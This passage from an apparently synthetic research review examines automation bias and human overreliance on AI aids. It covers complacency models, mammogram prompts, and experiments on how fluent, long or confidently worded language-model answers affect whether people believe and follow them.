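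### Models of learning and looking

Other computational models describe how people's behaviour changes as they work with an aid. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulates an operator with a network of simple connected units. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, the effect of a more complex task, and the effect of varying the aid's reliability. It also reproduces the finding that returning control to the operator from time to time helps prevent complacency. Such a network's abilities come from its connections, and it has no regard for machines or sense of shared blame. If it shows the same pattern as people, those feelings are not necessary for the pattern, although people may still have them.

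Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, model trust directly. They treat reliance as a long series of choices between automatic and manual control, in which the operator's preference carries over from one choice to the next. Their model can make numerical predictions about feedback loops like those in Parasuraman and Manzey's diagram.

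Christopher Wickens and his colleagues made such predictions for a simulated robotic arm like those astronauts use. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes the experiment. People moved the arm by hand, with a line on the screen showing the best path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The guidance was correct for six trials. On the seventh, wrong coordinates led the arm into a table, and the warning for nearby hazards also failed. The autopilot gave the best results when the guidance was right and the worst when it was wrong. Wickens compares this to felling trees, because taller trees fall harder.

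The model predicts how people divide their gaze. A part of the screen attracts more looks if it stands out, if something is likely to happen there and if the information matters, and fewer if it is far from where the person is already looking:

chance of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

The model includes effort and attention in the same equation. It predicted from the layout of the screens how long people would take to look at the display that showed the error, and therefore how often the arm would hit something or enter a forbidden zone. The predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.97.

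That correlation covers only three conditions, and chance would produce one at least as strong about one time in six. The more interesting result is that people did worse than the model predicted, a gap Wickens sums up as "The eyeball is attending. The mindball is not." A model of where people look can't explain errors by people who look at the right place but don't take in what they see. The gap therefore fits what Manzey found in his own simulator.

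### Harm without too much trust

All of these models start from people who rely on the aid. In a 2009 review, Alberdi and colleagues argue that an aid can cause errors even when people don't overtrust it, and they diagram the ways this could happen. They focus on omission errors with alerting systems, such as the prompts on mammograms.

One route to error begins when designers make the software more sensitive so that it misses fewer cancers. The added sensitivity usually produces more false prompts. Readers have to explain each one, and this takes time and concentration they would otherwise have used for searching. They may then overlook a cancer without having followed the computer. They may also dismiss a true prompt that appears among several obviously false ones, because they conclude that the prompts on that image mean nothing. Either error can happen even when the computer has marked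 the cancer correctly.

Rational use of prompts can also make a reader miss cancers that the computer did not mark. Suppose a clinic can recall 50 of every 1,000 women, and a reader working alone recalls the 50 with the most suspicious images, six of whom have cancer. Computer prompts then draw her attention to ten more women, two of whom have cancer. To recall them and stay within the limit, she drops the ten least suspicious cases from her own list, one of whom has cancer. She now finds seven cancers instead of six, but she has sent home a woman with cancer whom she would have recalled without the computer. An experiment that measured only how often readers found unprompted cancers would count this as automation bias, even though she made good use of the tool.

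Alberdi and colleagues call this behaviour "normative reliance" and point out that it can shift risk from one group to another. A tool that helps the average patient could harm patients of a certain age or ethnic group if it tends to miss the kinds of cancer they get.

These models also separate feeling less responsible from trusting the aid. Just knowing that a computer is available might make people try less hard, as they do in a group. People may also rely on a tool they mistrust when a case is very uncertain and they have nothing better to go on. Alberdi and colleagues report evidence of this with cancers that were hard to detect. If so, asking people how much they trust a tool would be a poor way to find out who is at risk of over-relying on it.

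The evidence for the separate routes is uneven. The mammogram experiments recorded readers' decisions, which can show that prompts did harm but not by which route. An experiment could test the lost-time route by varying the number of false prompts while keeping the marks on cancers the same. If readers with more false prompts missed more of the correctly marked cancers, excessive trust could not be the reason.

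### The 2025 review

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that trust and task complexity are the main influences on automation bias. They also list professional experience, knowledge of AI, time pressure, the order in which people see the advice, the kind of explanation and a liking for effortful thought. They think trust alone can't account for the bias, and they cite a study of dermatologists in which trust explained at most 24.1% of the variation in how much participants relied on the aid.

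Several factors can influence over-reliance through a single mechanism. Experience, time pressure and complexity could all matter because they change how much effort it takes to check the advice, in which case the effort account would explain all three. To establish that there is more than one mechanism, researchers have to show that two factors work in different ways, for example with a state-trace plot.

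Some of the review's conclusions also rest on only a few of its studies. One experiment, by Horowitz and Kahn on identifying aircraft, supplied 9,000 of the participants. It found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, those who knew almost nothing avoided it, and those who knew the most relied on it about as much as they should. Romeo and Conti say that making people accountable lacks empirical support, but they reviewed only one experiment on this, the small one with recruiters. Their search period excluded the flight experiment from 2000, in which accountability for accuracy reduced errors.

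Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. One was Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's work on teachers, and the others tested police officers and mental health practitioners. In all three, people tended to accept advice that matched their existing views and resist advice that didn't. Romeo and Conti reply that such studies can't account for people who express doubts about an AI and follow its wrong advice anyway, as the radiologists did in Gaube and colleagues' experiment. Both findings can be true, because people with a firm opinion may use the advice only to confirm it, while people without one may have little else to go on.

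### What would refute each model

A model with enough boxes and arrows can fit any result. If busy people make more errors, Parasuraman and Manzey's diagram allows workload as the explanation. If they don't, the person's character or state may have compensated. Alberdi and colleagues include arrows showing that a factor may increase or decrease the next one, depending on the circumstances. They acknowledge that their diagram is probably incomplete, so researchers could respond to an unexpected result by simply adding another box. Shaw and Nave's theory of cognitive surrender has a similar weakness when researchers infer surrender from the answer alone.

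The best reply is to say in advance which results would count against a model.

| Model | What would count against it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model | Complacency does not grow during error-free use, or rested people with one task and the knowledge to check still fail to take in the evidence | No sign of growth between five and 20 correct diagnoses |
| A single level of trust | Two conditions in which people act on alarms more but trust silence less | Rice and Hunt rejected this model |
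| Slower uptake of opposing evidence | People who resist wrong advice answer as fast as people without an aid | They were slower in both air traffic studies |
| Wickens's model of gaze | Errors depend little on when people look at the critical display | Good fit over three conditions, but more errors than predicted |
| Alberdi and colleagues' route through lost time | Extra false prompts do not affect how many marked cancers readers miss | No direct test |

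The result about growth is from a small experiment, and Parasuraman and Manzey could reply that most of the growth happens within the first five diagnoses. That reply would be reasonable if they predicted what should happen after one or two diagnoses. Lyell and Coiera's review found automation bias in people with a single task, but this is a less serious problem for Parasuraman and Manzey than it seems. Verification in those studies was typically complicated, so some participants may have lacked the knowledge to check the advice, and the model does not cover such people.

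Researchers can test mathematical models more strictly by setting all the parameters with one set of data and then predicting another. Strickland and colleagues' model, fitted to data from people using aids that are right 75% and 95% of the time, should be able to predict how often and how fast a new group will follow an aid that is right 85% of the time. Parasuraman and Manzey's diagram predicts only that the new group's results will fall between those for the other two aids, as does nearly every other explanation of automation bias.

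## Whether easy-to-read text from language models is believed more

Most of the aids described so far gave a diagnosis, a number or an alert. A language model answers in prose, which people may believe partly because it is easy to read. Psychologists call this ease of reading and understanding "processing fluency", and they found long before chatbots that people can mistake it for a sign of truth.

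### Ease as a sign of truth

*Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999) reports the classic test, in which Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read on the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to read. Several later studies also found an effect of print contrast, but it is usually smaller than the effect of repetition, which makes statements more familiar as well as easier to process.

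People may treat ease of reading as a sign of truth because the two usually go together. Christian Unkelbach tested this in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) by training people on statements where ease went with falsehood. Afterwards they took ease as a sign of falsehood. Those who learned this from print contrast also applied it to repeated statements. In *The differential effects of fluency* (2016), Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello found that the usual link was harder to reverse by training with repeated statements than with print contrast.

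Another explanation is that people respond to a change in ease, so a statement seems true when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several that were hard. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes this hypothesis and retests the print effect in two online studies.

### Why language models are a special case

Good writing used to take education and editing, so it was a rough sign that the writer was competent. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that language models have broken this link by making polished prose almost effortless. If, for example, 80% of accurate reports and 40% of inaccurate ones are well written, good writing doubles the odds that a report is accurate (0.8 / 0.4 = 2). If a language model writes all the reports and 98% of both kinds are well written, the ratio is 1, and good writing is no evidence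 either way.

Fluency became a less reliable sign of accuracy in machine translation before it did in text from language models. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) reports that only 434 of 43,911 translated passages in a 2016 competition, about 1%, read well but had the wrong meaning, so a reader could reasonably assume that a fluent translation was correct. Newer systems were more fluent, but they sometimes produced fluent sentences that had nothing to do with the original.

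Unkelbach's results suggest that people could learn to stop trusting easy-to-read text, but only if they find out which easy-to-read answers were wrong, and chatbot users often don't. If people respond only to changes in how easy text is to read, however, a chatbot whose writing is always easy to read should be believed little more because of it.

Ease of reading also can't explain why people accept a model's wrong answers in particular, since its right answers are just as easy to read. It could only make people accept more of both, which might do more good than harm if the model is nearly always right.

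### What each explanation predicts

Suppose people receive the same wrong answer in either smooth or clumsy prose. The table shows how often each explanation predicts they will follow the smooth version compared with the clumsy one, and what else it implies.

| Explanation | Smooth version followed | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | More | The difference shrinks when checking is easy |
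| Attention | More | Clumsy text makes people look again, whether the answer is right or wrong |
| Authority | More | People think the writer of the smooth version knows more |
| Anchoring | Equally often | The answer pulls just as hard in clumsy prose |
| Responsibility | Equally often | Only a change in who answers for errors matters |
| Rational reliance | Equally often, if people know that style is unrelated to accuracy | Style matters again if it predicts accuracy |

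The effort account predicts that easy-to-read text increases overreliance, because the text is easier to accept while looking up the facts takes as long as before. But if people can find the error just by reading the answer closely, easy-to-read text also makes checking easier. It could then reduce overreliance, as the highlighted path did in the maze experiments.

### Varying how easy the text is to read

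Zhang and colleagues asked 81 people recruited online to rate short academic summaries from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual). The false summaries, which described a made-up "Hua Dynasty" and a made-up molecule called "Theanine-B", matched the true ones in length and tone. Without any label or other help, people gave the false summaries an average of 6.28 and the true one 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant explained that the texts seemed "believable and well written".

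This experiment had no hard-to-read version, so it can't show that people believed the summaries because they were easy to read. The researchers had excluded people with expert knowledge of the topics, and the remaining participants might have judged clumsy summaries no more accurately. The true and false summaries also covered different topics. Without a label, the false summaries were about silk and matcha and the true one was about quantum computing. With a "Made with AI" label, the topics were reversed, and the true summaries scored 1.66 points higher than the false one. The results with and without the label would both follow if people found summaries about quantum computing about 1.1 points less believable, whether true or false, and true summaries about 0.6 points more believable.

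Martindale and Carpuat compared smooth and clumsy text. Their 89 participants read five machine translations of news passages. Only the fourth differed between groups, which read a good, a clumsy, or a smooth but misleading translation of the same passage. People reacted strongly to the clumsy translation and much less to the misleading one. Much of the reaction to the clumsy version may have been reasonable, because a translation that people can't understand is a bad one, even if its meaning is roughly right. This one was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise attentive readers misunderstood it.

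*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage for easier-to-read text. The 306 participants saw an English text beside a version that had supposedly been translated into Chinese and back. This version was either a language model's simplified paraphrase or the same paraphrase after a researcher had restored some of the lost content. For simple stories, people rated the restored version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, they rated the two equally, although the simplified version had only 14% word overlap with the original, compared with 45% for the restored version.

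People seem to have noticed missing content when the texts were easy to compare. With the harder passages, they may have been unable to compare the texts, or the easier reading may have made up for the loss. The researchers also tested the two versions in different periods instead of assigning them at random. An overall rating of a translation also does not measure whether people believe what it says.

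Making something harder to read or see can also make people suspicious of it. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), which tested video rather than text, reducing a video's visual clarity lowered its credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7. But 74% of the people who saw the less clear version thought someone had digitally altered it, compared with 14% of the others. That suspicion could explain the lower credibility.

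### Financial advice in three styles

The most carefully controlled comparison of writing styles is an experiment with 285 American adults. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha analyse it in two 2026 papers, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* and *Trustworthy FinAInce*. Because the participants are the same, the second paper is not a replication of the first.

The researchers wrote eight stories about people facing a financial decision, such as how to deal with credit card debt. A chatbot gave advice on each in a neutral, impersonal style. The researchers then rewrote the advice by hand, once in the measured style of a financial planner and once in the chatty style of an online forum. They kept the facts, figures, recommendation and main reasons the same. About a third of the participants saw correct labels for the source of the advice, a third saw no labels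 and a third saw wrong ones. Each person rated four pieces of advice on ten seven-point scales.

The table shows how ratings of the planner and forum styles differed from ratings of the AI style, in standard deviations.

| Rating | Planner style | Forum style |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | +0.47 | +0.53 |
| Clear reasoning | +0.30 | +0.17 |
| Likely to mislead a novice | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Source is knowledgeable | +0.20 | −0.19 |
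| Would trust it | +0.24 | No clear difference |
| Would follow it | +0.23 | No clear difference |

These effects are small. With a difference of 0.23, a randomly chosen rating of the planner style would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI style about 56% of the time.

People found the forum style much easier to read than the AI style but did not trust it more, so ease of reading was not enough on its own to create trust. They also thought the forum style's source knew less, which may have offset any trust gained from easier reading.

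The results for the planner style do not fit an explanation based on authority alone either. Without labels, people still rated it above the AI style on eight of the ten scales, including trust and willingness to follow the advice, but not on how knowledgeable the source seemed. If polish works by suggesting expertise, that rating should have risen too. But only 92 people saw the advice without labels, so the study could have missed a small rise.

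If people use style to guess who wrote the advice, style should matter less once a label tells them. *Trustworthy FinAInce* found no sign of this, as the effects of style and label added together. A "planner" label mainly raised ratings of the source's knowledge (by 0.23 standard deviations), while style had more effect on how clear and relevant the advice seemed. The first paper, however, found that the planner style's advantage in fitting the person's situation shrank when labels were wrong. People may also use style to judge how good a particular planner is, which a label would not prevent.

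So the experiment suggests that style does more than reveal the source, but not that ease of reading is the reason, because the styles also differed in tone, structure and type of reasoning. In five of the eight stories, independent readers also thought that one version, usually the forum version, might contain extra information.

Participants also ranked all three styles side by side for a new story. The planner style came first for 47%, the forum style for 29% and the AI style for 24%. When asked what had influenced them, 60% mentioned ease of reading and only 7% the stated source, though people may not know what swayed them.

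Surprisingly, the AI style was the hardest to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), by contrast, people found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Whether a language model's prose is easier to read therefore depends on what people compare it with. Its typical style may even count against it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants who said they judged posts by whether they sounded like AI gave AI-altered posts slightly lower ratings. This is only a correlation, but it resembles what Unkelbach's participants did after learning to associate ease with falsehood.

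The financial experiment did not measure what people would do. The researchers had checked the advice for accuracy, so trusting it was not overreliance. Participants judged it on behalf of someone in a story, with no money at stake and no way to check it. They also rated trust and willingness to follow the advice one after the other, so the second answer may largely repeat the first. Ratings can also differ from behaviour, as with the radiologists who rated supposed AI advice lower but did not follow it significantly less.

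### Longer answers and added reasons

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied the length of a model's explanation while keeping its answer the same. In this part of the study, 179 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), some with a short one (24 to 34 words) and some with no reasons. The researchers also varied how certain the model sounded, independently of length.

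People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and a long explanation raised their confidence further. But the explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would rate the right one higher 57% of the time with no explanations and 54% with long ones, compared with 50% by guessing.

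Processing fluency does not easily explain this result, because a 100-word explanation takes more work to read than a nine-word answer. The authority account fits better if people take length as a sign of knowledge. People might also reasonably expect a wrong answer to be harder to justify, although the explanations in this experiment gave them no usable clue about whether an answer was right. The experiment measured confidence, so it does not show that longer explanations made people follow more wrong answers.

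In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge a chatbot's answers to 15 reasoning problems. Seven of the answers were wrong. People caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. But with only seven wrong answers spread over three lengths, one or two unusually easy problems could have produced the higher rate for medium answers.

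The researchers created the errors by changing only the final conclusion and leaving the reasoning before it intact, so careful readers could have noticed the mismatch. Many people apparently missed this contradiction within a short text, much as Manzey's students missed one between the readings and the diagnosis.

Length can also matter because it makes checking harder. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of checking AI answers against a document: reading the whole document, using a tool that found relevant passages, or reading a language model's explanation of whether the answer was supported. Using the passage tool was faster than reading the whole document, and people's decisions were about as good. Reading the explanation was also fast, but people relied on it too much, and there was evidence that long answers made this worse. Long answers contain more to check,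 so the effort account could explain this result even if the prose itself had no special effect.

### Arguments for both answers

More fluent text does not always increase overreliance. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that people followed a model's errors less when they were also given its arguments for both sides. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's own first guess was right on three of the four. Everyone could question a chatbot, but half the participants first read one model-written argument for each answer.

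People who had read both arguments were more accurate than the other group on questions where the model's guess was wrong. They also moved less toward the model's guess in general. On average, the odds they gave it roughly tripled, while the other group's odds rose about fivefold. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, at 73% compared with 69%. The model alone scored 75%.

The researchers had not planned in advance to compare accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, and each person had only one such question. The chatbot also did not always stick to its first guess. In 20 of the 72 cases across both groups where people answered these questions correctly, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation.

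The result counts against the simple view that people believe a model more when they read more fluent text from it. Fluency could still have an effect, because the effects of two equally fluent arguments for opposite answers could cancel out. The second argument also gave people reasons to doubt the model's guess, which would help under the attention account but would also help a rational person. Separating the effect of the amount of text from the effect of which answer it supports would require a third group that reads two arguments for the same answer.

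A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues provides a rough comparison. In it, 106 freelancers checked a model's answers online, and half of them also received a list, written by the model, of things to look up. The list did not argue for the other answer, and it did not improve accuracy. The two groups got 73% and 74% right.

### No direct test so far

Sánchez searched for peer-reviewed studies of clinicians up to August 2026 and considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies in the review tested this directly. A limited search for later work, including work outside medicine, found no experiment that varied only how easy a model's wrong answers were to read and measured whether people followed them.

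One trial in Sánchez's review suggests that people don't always believe fluent text. Fifty physicians worked through difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, but physicians with access to it scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% of those without. If the physicians with access had simply believed what they read, they should have scored closer to 92%. The trial did not measure why they scored lower, and they may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions.

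A direct test could give people right and wrong answers from a model in three versions: clear print with smooth wording, faint print with smooth wording, and clear print with clumsy wording. Faint print makes text harder to read without suggesting that the writer is less able. If people followed fewer wrong answers in faint print, ease of reading itself would affect whether they follow advice. If only clumsy wording had that effect, people would more likely be treating smooth wording as a sign of expertise.

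The experiment would also need a button that opens a reliable source, and a record of who presses it. If people pressed it more often when the print was faint, they would be catching errors by checking. If they checked no more often but rejected more right answers as well as wrong ones, they would be distrusting whatever was hard to read.

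## Whether confident wording from language models is followed more

A chatbot can word the same answer as "It's definitely Tarawa" or "I'm not sure, but it might be Tarawa". The first wording expresses more confidence that the answer is correct, while the second contains a hedge, a phrase that signals doubt. Both are easy to read, so processing fluency can't explain why people would follow one more than the other.

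People rely on answers much more often when the wording is confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of the trivia answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's".

### When confident wording is evidence

Following the more confident answer is reasonable if confident wording is more common in right answers than in wrong ones, and the bigger the difference, the stronger the reason to follow it. The same applies to good writing.

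Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If it words 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong answers confidently, the odds that a confident answer is right are 4 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

Someone new to a chatbot doesn't know how often its confident and hedged answers are right. People who say "definitely" are probably right more often than people who say "maybe", so it is reasonable to start by assuming the same of a chatbot. An experiment in which participants never learn which answers were right therefore can't show that following confident wording is a bias.

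The explanations make different predictions about people who have seen how accurate the model is. Someone who relies on it rationally should learn to ignore confident wording that doesn't track accuracy. Someone who defers to the machine should keep believing its confident answers, and someone who is saving effort should keep relying on the wording because that is easier than checking the answer. On the attention account, a hedge sends people back to the evidence, so they should reject more wrong answers but still accept most of the right ones. If the hedge only reduced their trust, they would reject more of both.

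Models' wording has not been a very good guide to their reliability so far. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that models hedge little and inconsistently. In a 2023 study it cites, models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

### Overconfident answers in several languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, combined models' errors with people's reactions in one measure:

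overreliance risk = (share of confident answers that people rely on) × (share of confident answers that are wrong)

To find the first share, they recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person answered 30 hard geography questions in that language and 30 in English. Participants saw only the start of the AI's response, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use it or look up the answer later. To find the second share, they gave 7,494 exam questions in five languages to three models from 2024, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and prompted the models to say how sure they were.

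For GPT-4o in English, the risk is 0.6634 × 0.1126 ≈ 7.5%.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
| Smaller Llama's confident answers that were wrong | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
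| Overreliance risk, smaller Llama | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

Multiplying the two shares gives the true risk only if people rely on right and wrong confident answers equally often. Participants couldn't treat them differently because they never saw the answers. In ordinary use, people can see the answer and reject some of the errors, which would lower the risk. The two shares also come from different questions, because the models were tested on exam questions and the people on geography questions.

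The measure counts the harm from following confident answers but not the benefit. Of every 100 confident responses from GPT-4o in English, people would follow about 7 wrong answers and reject about 30 right ones (0.337 × 0.887). Whether they relied on GPT-4o too much depends on how much effort it takes to look things up.

Confident wording from the smaller Llama model barely indicated whether an answer was right. In English, 38% of its confident answers were wrong, compared with about 41% of its answers overall. Participants couldn't have discovered this, because they never learned whether an answer was right.

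GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, with weak expressions in 59% of its comments, but the same bilinguals relied more on Japanese answers than on English ones at every level of certainty. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people take a hedge less seriously in a language where hedging is normal. That could be a sound inference, because when most speakers hedge, a hedge is weak evidence of doubt and confident wording is unusually strong evidence of certainty.

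People relied even more on answers with no statement about certainty than on confidently worded ones. Models rarely include such a statement unless prompted, so their usual answers may carry the highest risk of over-reliance.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested how hedged wording affected 404 people in the United States. They answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers presented as coming from an AI search engine. The researchers had collected these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

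In two of the groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and the other saw impersonal ones ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 94 | 92 |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
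| Correct overall | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on either measure. Even with first-person hedges, people did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

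The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedges still improved accuracy because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people agree with it less would have helped. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from about 93% to 89% when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same with an AI that was wrong only 10% of the time, hedging an answer would reduce accuracy by about 2.5 points on average. Random hedges would break even if the AI were wrong about 30% of the time.

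First-person hedges may also have made people doubt the whole system. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, 43.6% of participants' responses were correct in the first-person group, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge and 32.8% in the impersonal group. Participants' explanations fit this, since about 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed them to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The accuracy comparison was exploratory, and chance could explain the difference.

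### What people can tell from an explanation

A model can have useful information about its own accuracy that never reaches the user. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. They calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, then asked people to read the model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right.

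The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates of the chance that an answer was right were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers call the first problem the discrimination gap and the second the calibration gap.

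The gaps suggest that some overreliance comes from what the text leaves out. When every answer comes with an equally confident explanation, a reader who knows little about the subject can hardly tell which answers are wrong, however carefully they read.

In a second experiment, the explanations said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. People became more confident in the answers as the wording became surer. Longer explanations in the same experiment also made them more confident, though neither wording nor length had anything to do with accuracy. But both gaps were narrower among only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so people can use such wording well when it is informative.

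Knowing which of the model's answers were doubtful did not improve people's own answers to multiple-choice questions, because most people knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when the model hedged. Across the experiments, when people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### Learning what a model's confidence is worth

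Without feedback, people rarely notice that an AI is overconfident. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had people identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. When the AI's stated confidence averaged 80%, only 26% of participants recognised that it was overconfident. Participants in this group followed wrong advice more often (41%) than those whose AI's stated confidence averaged 70% (28%).

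In a second experiment, 74% of participants recognised that the AI was overconfident. Participants had seen whether each answer was right, but the researchers had also told them about the overconfidence, so it is unclear how much they learned from experience. Even with feedback, someone would need to see roughly 80 answers to clearly tell a success rate of 70% from one of 80%. The extra information also made people trust the AI's predictions less and reject more of its good advice, and their overall results did not improve.

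Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved toward the AI's stated confidence, and that this could persist after people stopped working with the AI. Feedback on whether decisions were correct weakened the effect.

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides the best test of learning because participants received feedback 50 times and nobody told them how the AI's confidence worked. On each trial, 200 participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour an AI thought had the most dots and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants earned one cent for each correct judgment.

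The AI's confidence matched its accuracy for one group, was too high for a second and was too low for a third. For a fourth, the AI was right more often when it was less confident.

| Stated confidence | Correct judgments, first ten trials | Correct judgments, last ten | Wrong answers accepted, first ten | Wrong answers accepted, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 62% | 86% | 48% | 18% |
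| Too high | 55% | 87% | 62% | 19% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | 68% | 35% |

People with the overconfident AI ended up doing as well as those whose AI stated its confidence sensibly. Li and Steyvers describe how they adapted with a formula:

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × (log-odds of stated confidence)

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its stated confidence. For the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 while w rose from around 0.55 to around 2.8. In terms of what people believed:

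- stated confidence of 50%: believed accuracy fell from about 65% to 13%
- stated confidence of 90%: believed accuracy rose from about 86% to 99%

They had not fully corrected by the end. According to the formula, they believed that answers with a stated confidence of 70% were right 62% of the time, when only about a quarter were. Still, a fixed habit of deferring to a confident machine would not have produced this much change in 50 trials.

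Reversed confidence was harder. In that group, 44% of people were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Li and Steyvers describe them as resistant to changing their initial beliefs. But their average w had fallen to 0.01 from a positive starting value, so on average they had stopped following the AI's confidence without learning to do the opposite. (The average could also hide some people who still followed it and others who had begun to reverse it.)

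The experiment did not test the case that would best separate the explanations, in which confidence has no relation to accuracy. In all four groups, someone who made perfect use of the AI's stated confidence could have been right 97% of the time. Participants had no evidence to check, so the results provide little evidence about people who use confident wording to avoid checking. The AI also gave its confidence as percentages, which may be easier to learn from than phrases such as "I'm fairly sure".

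People can also become too cautious after a few confident errors. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people bet up to ten cents on whether each of 60 answers from a simulated AI was right. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all confident and wrong, after which the AI's confidence was reliable again. Over the last 20 answers, this group bet an average of 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents in a group that never saw the confident errors. Betting less straight after the errors was sensible, because people couldn't know that the errors had stopped, but it was probably too cautious after another 25 answers with reliable confidence. Answers that were right but unconfident reduced the bets less than the confident errors did.

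In some experiments, people seem not to learn from feedback, perhaps because a sensible change in belief can be too small to report. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people, who saw after each one whether the AI had been right and then estimated its future accuracy. In 67.3% of cases the estimate did not change. If someone thinks an AI is 80% accurate because it got eight of ten earlier answers right, one more right answer should raise their estimate to (8 + 1) / 11 ≈ 82%, which many people would still call 80%. One wrong answer should lower it to 8 / 11 ≈ 73%. Consistent with this, people were more likely to change their estimate when the result differed more from what they expected. The experiment did not vary how confident the AI sounded.

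### Whether a hedge makes people check

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw first-person hedges said they had used their own web search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others, which fits the attention account. However, they did not click the AI's links more often for hedged answers, and overall they did not search significantly more than people who saw no hedges. They may have shifted their searches toward the hedged answers without searching much more.

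The accuracy figures look more like a loss of trust than better checking. In the first-person group, a hedge reduced the odds that people accepted a wrong answer by about 30%, and the odds that they accepted a right one by at least as much. If hedges had mainly made people check more carefully, acceptance of wrong answers should have fallen much more than acceptance of right ones. Some people probably checked, and others became less willing to agree.

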